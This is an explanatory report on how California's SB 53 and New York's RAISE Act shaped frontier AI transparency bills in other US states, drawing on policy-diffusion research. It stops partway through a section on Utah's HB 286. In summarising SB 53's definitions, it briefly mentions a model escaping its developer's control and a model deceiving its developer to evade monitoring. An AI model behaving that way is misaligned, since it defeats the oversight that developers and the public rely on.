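# How frontier AI transparency laws spread from California and New York to other US states

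## What the California and New York laws require

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to a state office. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills with a similar structure. It is unclear whether the earlier texts served as templates and, if so, whether advocacy groups, legislators or AI companies brought them to other states. It is also unclear what a further state law adds when Congress or the White House may override it. Answering both questions requires knowing what the first texts contained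 and when, because the California and New York bills changed a great deal before becoming law.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can do many different tasks, like the models behind general chatbots. "Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable foundation models of its day, but a statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any used in later fine-tuning.

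*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the policy institute CSIS, traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order is no longer in effect, but state legislators kept its threshold.

Developers can estimate computation before training begins, but it is a crude proxy for danger. Critics of California's first frontier bill argued that a fixed computation threshold would in time catch routine models and miss smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training, according to Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment in *The State of State AI Law* (2025). SB 53 therefore adds a test of company size. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue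 in the previous year. The revenue test spares small firms these duties but does not address the risk from small, dangerous models, which the legislature conceded in the bill's findings might need further legislation.

### How a state bill becomes law, and what can override it

States took up frontier AI transparency because Congress had passed no law on it. Supporters of the first California bill gave this reason, and in mid-2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which left states free to pass them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he offered it as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

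A legislator introduces a state bill in one chamber. A committee examines it and often rewrites it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. Both chambers must finish before the session's deadline. The last amendments to both SB 53 and RAISE came within ten days of the final vote. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. New York governors can also use a chapter amendment, which means signing the bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a follow-up law changing it on agreed terms. A bill can therefore keep its number or name while its content changes almost completely, so anyone who claims that one state copied another has to specify which version.

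Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. SB 53, for example, preempts any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted on or after January 1, 2025. Congress could similarly preempt state laws by setting a federal ceiling or a federal floor. A ceiling would bar state rules stricter than the federal standard, so a low ceiling would displace most of the requirements in laws like SB 53. A floor would bar only weaker rules, leaving states free to adopt stricter ones. The Trump administration has sought to displace state AI laws since 2025, and much of the value of a new state law depends on whether Congress adopts a ceiling, a floor, or neither.

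### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut a model down before they started training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to an outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's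 *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the successor bill. Developers would have faced new liability if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and cloud computing providers would have had to monitor customers who were training AI. The shutdown requirement worried open-source developers in particular, because they cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

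The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. However, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, so long as it was based on evidence.

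These reasons only partly fit the later history. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold, adds a revenue test that concentrates the main duties on even fewer companies, and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. His objection to size thresholds therefore cannot have been decisive on its own. The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties, with no liability for harms, no shutdown requirement and no ban on risky releases.

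### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Alongside the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group on how the state should govern AI. The group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on June 17.

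The working group started from a dilemma that an international panel of scientists had already described. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. The group therefore favoured laws that produce evidence. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and testing, that whistleblowers have legal protection, that independent evaluators be able to check companies' claims, and that a reporting system collect reports of harms that occur after release. In support, it cited historical cases, including the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had information about their products' harms that the public lacked. It called the approach "trust but verify". It also advised keeping thresholds open to revision, noting that recent models needed less computation than earlier ones to reach a given level of performance.

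The working group, which officially advised California before the state had a transparency bill of its own, took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues noted, however, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety and security protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. They also urged states to work towards harmonised rules, to spare developers the cost of complying with many different ones, and hoped that California could provide a blueprint beyond its borders.

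### SB 53

SB 53 was a narrower bill when Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on May 28. Amendments made on July 8, when the bill was already in the Assembly, added the transparency duties. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written that week by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, connected the change to the working group's final report from June. The Assembly committee's staff also described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

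New York's legislature had passed RAISE 26 days earlier. Wiener's July text and RAISE both used the term "safety and security protocol" and a threshold of about 100 casualties, which might suggest that Wiener's text borrowed from New York's. The shared term is weak evidence of this, because both bills could have taken it from SB 1047, which used it first.

At the July 16 committee hearing, staff proposed yearly third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text dropped the audits, sent incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, and set the revenue test at $500 million, up from $100 million in the July proposal. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The next day the Senate, no longer unanimous, accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes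 to 8, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law requires each large frontier developer to write a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages risks from models that it uses only inside the company. The state does not set the capability thresholds or judge whether the precautions are good enough. Instead, the law makes a company's own published commitments legally binding. A developer can therefore limit its obligations by committing to little,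 although it must still address every topic and may not make materially misleading statements.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

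Other duties follow from the framework:

- Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played.
- Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
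- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not punish or silence covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the July version counted any unauthorised access. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

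### The RAISE Act, as passed and as rewritten

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored RAISE in New York. The Senate bill, which dates from March 27, 2025, originally included a section on employee protections and referred to audit reports, but both were gone by the time the two chambers passed it on June 12. Secondary accounts of the passed bill are not always reliable. Phillips-Robins and Singer, for instance, wrote that the New York bill avoided a computing threshold, but the text as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has one at 10^26 operations. The table compares the passed text with its replacement and with SB 53.

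| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
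| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The June 2025 version of RAISE was closer to SB 1047 than any version of SB 53 was. It kept SB 1047's prohibition on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required developers to both implement and describe appropriate safeguards. It also covered smaller models that a company had produced by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider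 to repeat the tests.

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9, almost six months after passing it. California enacted SB 53 in the meantime. Phillips-Robins and Singer had pointed out in July that the long gap would give events in other states time to influence her decision, and MultiState predicted in October that Newsom's signature would give her political cover to sign and might bring the two laws closer. Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and made clear that she was signing because legislators had agreed to changes.

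The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, followed on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with one whose definitions, framework topics and transparency reports follow SB 53. *The new frontier*, by David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls this a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of other governments to follow California. New York clearly borrowed from SB 53, but California's example may not have been the only reason, since AI companies were lobbying both governors.

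New York's amended law still has provisions of its own. It keeps the 72-hour deadline from the June text and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the office naming its major owners. These developers share the office's running costs. The office can write rules, including ones that require further disclosures, and must publish a yearly report from 2028. It may also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule, if that rule is at least substantially equivalent. Developers that chose this route would still have to send the office copies of their federal incident reports, and failing to meet the federal rule would violate the New York law.

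On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill to restore some of what the amendment removed. It would have the new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* shows the bill in committee.

### Three explanations for the spread

Advocacy groups could have brought the text to other states. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) identifies the group as a co-sponsor of SB 1047. A year later, the group sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project. Groups that keep their drafts and contacts from one bill to the next are well placed to offer them to legislators in another state.

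Legislators could also have copied bills without help. Bills are public, Wiener reworked his own failed proposal, and Newsom invited other states to follow California. A legislator with a small staff saves a lot of work by using a text that has already made it through committees, industry objections and a governor's review.

The texts may also have spread because companies preferred them. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, so the law largely requires those firms to continue what they were doing. CSIS found that modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law, while more demanding ones have failed. A company that must comply with such a law in California has reason to want the next state's law to match it. The three explanations could all be true. An advocacy group may supply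 a draft to a legislator who was already looking for one, and companies may then find it acceptable.

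## How laws spread between states, and what traces each route leaves

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Similar laws in several states do not prove that this happened. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies become more alike for whatever reason. Frontier AI laws could plausibly have converged without diffusion, because legislators in every state were looking at the same few companies and the same inaction in Congress. Determining whether advocacy groups, legislators or companies carried the text between states requires knowing how earlier state laws spread and what evidence each route left.

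### Early adopters and their followers

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, scored states on how early they adopted 88 programs, from highway departments to civil rights laws. For each program, the first state to adopt scored 0, the last scored 1, and a state that adopted halfway through the period scored 0.5. Walker then subtracted each state's average from 1 to get its innovation score. New York came first with 0.656, followed by Massachusetts, California, New Jersey and Michigan. Illinois was thirteenth of 48, and Mississippi was last with 0.298. Larger, wealthier and more industrial states generally scored higher.

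Walker described New York, Massachusetts, California and Michigan as regional pace setters, each followed mostly by states in its own part of the country. Legislators in all four have introduced frontier AI bills. His data end in 1965, but if these states still tend to act early, their legislators might have taken up frontier AI even without any text to copy.

Walker's account fits Illinois less well. He thought officials there compared their state with Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania or New Jersey, and were unlikely to treat New York or California as a legitimate guide. If Illinois did take its frontier AI law from one of those two states, regional habit doesn't explain it. The influence of a national group or company might, or legislators may follow distant states more closely than they did in the 1960s.

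Walker argued that officials have too little time to compare every option, so they look for a state that has already dealt with a similar problem and copy it. A working example helps them answer opponents who predict disaster, and it can also make delay embarrassing. Governor Walter Edge of New Jersey wrote that he would have preferred more time to study an antidiscrimination law in the 1940s, but that it was politically impossible to postpone it once New York had passed one.

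Neighbouring states may also act at about the same time because they have similar problems, as Frances and William Berry pointed out. To separate this cause from the influence of neighbours, their 1990 paper, *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, followed the states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern lottery, until 1986. For each year that a state began without a lottery, they recorded whether it adopted one. States did so in only about 3% of these observations. Their model scores each observation on the state's finances, income, religious makeup and election calendar, adds 0.25 for every neighbour that already has a lottery, and converts the total into a probability using the normal curve.

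An otherwise average state with poor finances in an election year had a predicted 2.1% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbouring state had one, 6.3% if two did and 30% if six did. For a state with moderate finances in the year after an election, having six such neighbours raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. Neighbours' lotteries therefore had the most effect where politicians already had reasons to act. Only three frontier AI laws have been enacted, which is far too few for a similar calculation.

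### Four mechanisms

Even where one adoption does lead to another, the reasons can differ. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four of them on antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000:

- Learning: officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. A city council might restrict smoking in restaurants after seeing that restaurants in other cities kept their customers.
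- Competition: officials consider what they would gain or lose economically, given their neighbours' rules. A council might hold back from a smoking ban because diners could drive to the next town.
- Imitation: officials copy a government that they want to resemble. A small city might adopt a ban because the nearest larger city has one.
- Coercion: a higher government applies pressure or takes the decision away. The federal government got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money.

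Imitation, unlike learning, does not depend on how the policy turned out. According to Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, officials may copy even a failed policy because they see a relevant similarity between their state and the one that adopted it.

Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. When the share of a state's population living under local smoking restrictions rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt one rose by 49%. A city with three equally large cities nearby, none with a restriction, had 14% lower odds of adopting one than a city with no near neighbours. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction in a given year if its nearest larger neighbour already had one.

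These figures come from testing each mechanism separately. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the effect of the larger neighbour fell from a factor of about 3 to about 1.6, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. Two years after the larger city acted, the effect of imitation had fallen by about half, while the effects of learning and competition had fallen by less than a quarter.

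Legislators could learn little from the results of earlier frontier AI laws. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when Illinois enacted its law, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. They could still learn about the politics, for instance that such a bill could survive industry opposition and be signed into law. Competition might also lead states to adopt matching texts. Shipan and Volden expect governments to copy one another where uniform rules bring economic benefits, and a company that operates nationally benefits from one set of reporting duties.

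Coercion had the largest effect in their data. A state antismoking law reduced the odds of a local law by 26%, but a state law that preempted local rules reduced them by 94%. The tobacco industry promoted preemptive state laws to stop cities from adopting stricter ones. A federal ceiling on state AI laws would work in much the same way, but the 94% figure can't be applied to it because states, unlike cities, have their own constitutional powers.

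### Model bills

Outside groups can also give the same text to legislators in many states, so similar bills can appear without one state following another. The best-studied of these groups is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation founded in 1973 that brings companies and state legislators together to write model bills. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) reports in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, while legislators paid $50. Company members could in practice block a draft that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC also answered legislators' research questions and sent witnesses to hearings, which could help them defend bills they took from the group.

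Hertel-Fernandez studied which legislators used these texts by combining leaked ALEC documents from 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC bills were more likely to become law in states where legislators had fewer resources and spent less of their time on legislation, where conservatives governed, and where legislators regarded business as their constituency. In a second dataset, which covered individual sponsors, Republicans, conservatives and junior members were more likely to sponsor ALEC bills. He concluded that a prewritten bill is most useful to a legislator who shares the group's aims but lacks the staff to draft one.

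The evidence on staff and experience is mixed, however. Joshua Jansa and Kristin Garrett, who study the spread of state laws, report that Mary Kroeger used a different method and found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely, not less, to introduce ALEC bills. Both researchers found that conservative legislators were more likely to introduce them, which suggests that agreement with the group is a more consistent factor than a shortage of staff. California and New York have unusually well-staffed legislatures, but few legislative staff anywhere specialize in frontier AI, so even legislators in these states might want outside help.

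Model bills account for a noticeable amount of state law. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a leading business lobbying group, with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators introduced 10,370 bills derived from the proposals, about 550 a year, and enacted 1,573 of them (15%), about 80 a year. Their method counts bills that share either language or concepts with a proposal, so not all of these bills contain copied passages. ALEC claimed that 826 of its bills were introduced in 2009 and 115 enacted, a similar rate of 14%.

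In *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, Jansa and Garrett (2015) looked more directly at who copies from whom. They collected every state law limiting insurance coverage for abortion and every state law on the right to use force in self-defence, often called "Stand Your Ground". The anti-abortion group Americans United for Life had promoted a model bill on the first subject, and ALEC had promoted one on the second. They linked each state's law to the earlier text it most resembled, either another state's law or the group's model bill. In both of the resulting networks, the group was the most central member.

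The result shows that laws can appear to have spread from state to state when most of the legislators were using the same outside draft. It does not show how often groups are the source of state laws in general, because the study covered two subjects on which a group was already known to be circulating a draft.

### How researchers measure copied text, and when the measure misleads

Jansa and Garrett used cosine similarity, a technique that also serves to detect plagiarism. In its simplest form, a program counts how often each word occurs in each text. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the counts of word *i* in texts *a* and *b*, then

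similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill, and whole passages were identical.

Two bills can have a high similarity score and still differ in an important legal way. "A developer shall report an incident" has six different words, and "A developer shall not report an incident" has the same six plus one more. Their similarity is 6 / (√6 × √7), or about 0.93, although the second sentence reverses the duty. In a bill of several thousand words, changing a revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would barely affect the score. A bill can also score low despite being borrowed, if a legislator rewords it. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator and later governor, recalled that he would bring ideas home from ALEC meetings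 and "disguise them a little bit" before claiming them as his own.

The score is also the same in both directions, so only dates or other records can indicate which text came first. Even dates may not identify the origin. Oklahoma's legislators took their wording from ALEC's Stand Your Ground model, but ALEC wrote that model after Florida had adopted a similar provision in 2005, so part of the idea came from another state. Two bills may also resemble each other because both borrowed from a third, as RAISE and SB 53 may have done with SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol".

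Copied mistakes are much better evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same one independently. Walker cites a 1931 California fair trade law that twenty states followed verbatim or with minor changes. Ten of them copied two serious typographical errors. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states instead copied Arkansas's law, which reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists. A researcher who had only the state laws would have credited Arkansas rather than the trade group.

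For frontier AI bills, the equivalent would be an odd definition, a misplaced cross-reference or a clause that makes sense only in another state's law. Such a trace would show which version a drafter used, but not whether a lobbyist sent the file or a legislative aide downloaded it.

### State privacy laws after 2018

Consumer privacy is a recent case in which the first state's law did not become the main template. California's Consumer Privacy Act, enacted in 2018, lets consumers sue companies over certain data breaches. Legislators in Washington State worked on a differently structured bill that drew on European data protection law and had support from large technology companies, including Microsoft. The bill failed in several sessions, partly because the two chambers disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue.

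In 2021, Virginia enacted a privacy law structured much like Washington's and let only its attorney general enforce it. More than a dozen states have since passed broad privacy laws, and most followed Virginia's structure instead of California's. These laws also give individuals no general right to sue. OpenAI has cited the privacy laws as a precedent for its approach to state AI legislation.

A text can fail in the state where legislators wrote it and still become the usual model in other states, if it suits the companies that would have to comply. This does not prove that companies supplied the text each time. A legislator might have chosen Virginia's version because it had already passed and would meet less opposition. Still, the right to sue privately, which companies most wanted to avoid, largely disappeared as the laws spread. To test whether company preferences also explain how frontier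 AI laws spread, a researcher can check which duties disappear from one bill to the next.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what we would expect to find if each explanation for the spread of frontier AI laws were the main one. The last column lists findings that might look decisive but fit at least two explanations.

| Evidence | Advocacy groups carried the text | Legislators copied it themselves | Companies promoted it | Fits more than one |
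|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Similar bills appear in several states at once, some before any state has enacted the text | Bills follow a vote or signature in another state | Company support grows once a law they can accept is in force | Many bills in January, when most legislatures begin their sessions |
| Wording | Bills share passages found in no earlier public bill, or provisions the group lost elsewhere | Bills follow one public text, including its mistakes | Bills follow the version companies accepted and omit stricter duties | A close match with SB 53 |
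| Sponsors | Legislators in different states work with the same group | Sponsors have worked on technology before and name another state's bill as their source | Sponsors replace their text after talks with companies | A sponsor with no record on AI |
| Witnesses | The same group testifies in several states, starting with the first hearing | Witnesses are mostly local, or are legislators from the earlier state | Companies oppose a bill until it matches existing law, then support it | Groups and companies both testify in favour |
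| Later amendments | Changes restore audits or liability that another state dropped | Changes answer local objections | Changes remove differences from laws already in force | A governor asks for consistency with another state |

The last row can be hard to interpret. For example, either company lobbying or the governor's own preference for California's text could explain New York's chapter amendment, so evidence about who proposed an amendment is more useful than the amended text. It is more informative when a duty that companies opposed in California reappears in another state's bill, because companies are unlikely to have put it there. But an advocacy group might have supplied it, or a legislator might have found it in the public record of an abandoned draft.

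The date of a company's public endorsement also matters. If a company endorses a bill only after legislators have settled its text, the endorsement shows that the company could accept the bill, and perhaps that it helped negotiate the final version, but not that it brought the bill to the state.

The wording test works best when researchers have the model bill. Hertel-Fernandez could trace ALEC's influence in 1995 because someone had leaked the group's documents. If an advocacy group or company privately sends a draft to a single legislator, the first public copy is the bill itself, and the legislator appears to have written it. Researchers can then identify the author only through emails, lobbying disclosures and participants' accounts.

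## Frontier bills introduced in other states in 2025 and 2026

By early March 2026, legislators in at least nine states besides California and New York had introduced bills with provisions on frontier models. Of the nine, only Illinois has enacted a frontier transparency law. Massachusetts may still follow. Negotiators from its two chambers have until January 5, 2027, to agree on a bill, and the Senate version includes a frontier transparency law. In Utah, a Republican's bill died after the White House opposed it. How far the idea seems to have spread depends on the definition of a frontier bill, which varies among the organisations that track state legislation.

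### How trackers count frontier bills

MultiState found a dozen "AI safety" bills in nine states in 2025, among 1,102 bills related to AI. It used the term for bills that, like SB 53, put duties on the developers of AI models instead of on the businesses that use them. MultiState also counted 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to a 2024 Colorado law, and 320 bills on deepfakes.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports a higher share for the same year, mostly because it started from a shorter list. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, amend criminal law or deal with areas such as elections and public education. They classified 2.9% of the bills (six or seven) as frontier or foundation model bills. A separate "AI Safety" category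 held another 5.4%, so "AI safety" means something different here than in MultiState's count.

Gluck and colleagues counted 20 of the 210 bills as enacted, but they included any bill that had passed both chambers, even if the governor had not yet acted. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) later lists at least two of the 20, California's SB 11 and AB 1064, as vetoed, so states enacted at most 18 of the 210, or 8.6%.

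The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives a bill its frontier code if any provision applies only to foundation, frontier or general-purpose models. The March 3, 2026 version has 12 such entries outside California and New York, with four from Illinois and one each from Connecticut, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont and Virginia. Because one provision is enough, the list includes broader bills, such as Connecticut's SB 5 and Vermont's HB 341, that also regulate other kinds of AI.

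Including California and New York, the IAPP's 2026 list covers 11 states, compared with nine in MultiState's count for 2025. This is weak evidence of growth because the definitions differ and some bills on the IAPP's list, such as Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668, date from 2025.

States had enacted 109 new laws on all AI subjects by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The number of states with at least one new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although the legislatures of ten states without one were still in session.

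### What became of the bills

The table lists the bills outside California and New York. Entries that describe a bill by its number of duties draw on the IAPP's tracker, which sorts duties into 12 kinds, such as incident reporting, risk assessment and third-party review.

| State | Bill | Main duties | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | HB 3506 | Publish a safety and security protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, undergo a yearly third-party audit | Failed |
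| Illinois | HB 4705 / SB 3261 | Publish a public safety and child protection plan, undergo third-party audits, protect whistleblowers | Failed |
| Illinois | HB 4799 / SB 3312 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Failed under these numbers |
| Illinois | SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a transparency report in return for protection from liability | Failed |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly third-party audit, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed July 6, 2026 |
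| Massachusetts | S 2630 | Three kinds of duty on developers | Not enacted |
| Massachusetts | S 3228 (economic development bill) | Publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and more frequent outside evaluations of catastrophic risk | In conference committee |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Five kinds of duty on developers | Not enacted |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Five kinds of duty on developers, covering frontier models and generative AI | Not enacted |
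| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Five kinds of duty on developers, covering frontier models and generative AI | Not enacted |
| Utah | HB 286 | Publish a public safety plan and a child protection plan, report safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Died in the House, March 2026 |
| Vermont | HB 341 | Five kinds of duty, covering frontier models, generative AI and automated decisions | Not enacted |
| Virginia | HB 713 / SB 365 | One kind of duty on developers | Not enacted |

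Many of the failed bills came from Illinois, partly because its legislators tried several approaches in one session. SB 3444, for example, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published the required documents. It would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Illinois SB 3312 failed, but a similar bill, SB 315, became law. Both are titled the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and both would send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. The IAPP's March list includes SB 3312 but not SB 315, which became law four months later. Anyone who followed only the bills on that list would have concluded that Illinois rejected the idea.

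The enactment rate outside California and New York therefore depends on whether bill numbers, proposals or states are counted. Without Vermont's HB 341, which covers several kinds of AI, the table has 15 bill numbers, one of which became law (7%). If bills with matching texts in the two chambers count once, and SB 315 counts as the continuation of SB 3312, there are 11 proposals and the rate is 9%. One of the seven states (14%) enacted a law. If Massachusetts also enacted one, all three rates would double.

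One of the 11 proposals succeeded, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41% for the success rate. This range is far too wide to show that frontier bills succeed more or less often than other AI bills, even if we assume that one state's outcome did not influence another's.

Bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, had spread much further by mid-2026. Brennen counts more than 100 introduced in 2026 and 14 enacted, a rate of less than 14%. The difference between this rate and the rate for frontier bills could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap in new laws comes from the number of bills introduced, with roughly ten chatbot bills for every frontier bill.

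Like the frontier bills, most of the chatbot laws build on laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. Eight of the states that adopted chatbot laws in 2026 had Republican governors and legislatures, so Republican legislators do not reject an idea merely because those two states had it first. A bill's subject probably matters more than its origin. Chatbots had already featured in lawsuits over harm to children, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws exempted child safety. Brennen thinks the exemption may have made the order less of a deterrent to such bills.

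He looked for a simpler effect of the order, which threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money, but did not find that states with more to lose had held back from enacting AI laws. States that had enacted AI laws by July stood to receive $742 million on average, compared with $921 million for the others. But counting California alone among the states with laws, as he expected to be the case by the end of the year, would reverse the gap, with averages of $874 million for states with laws and $780 million for the others.

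These counts don't show who brought the bills to a state, because each bill adds one to the total whether it came from an advocacy group with a draft, a legislator who copied SB 53 or a company that wanted uniform rules. Dates are slightly more informative. Gluck and colleagues named the Michigan bill and Illinois HB 3506 in an account that described SB 53 and RAISE as still awaiting their governors' signatures. The legislators who introduced the Michigan and Illinois bills therefore could not have been following an enacted law, although they could have drawn on SB 1047 or on the drafts then before the California and New York legislatures.

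### Utah HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to manage technology sales at Google and Workday, introduced HB 286 on January 19, 2026. His announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said AI experts and child safety groups had given extensive input but did not make clear who wrote the text. It also claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill.

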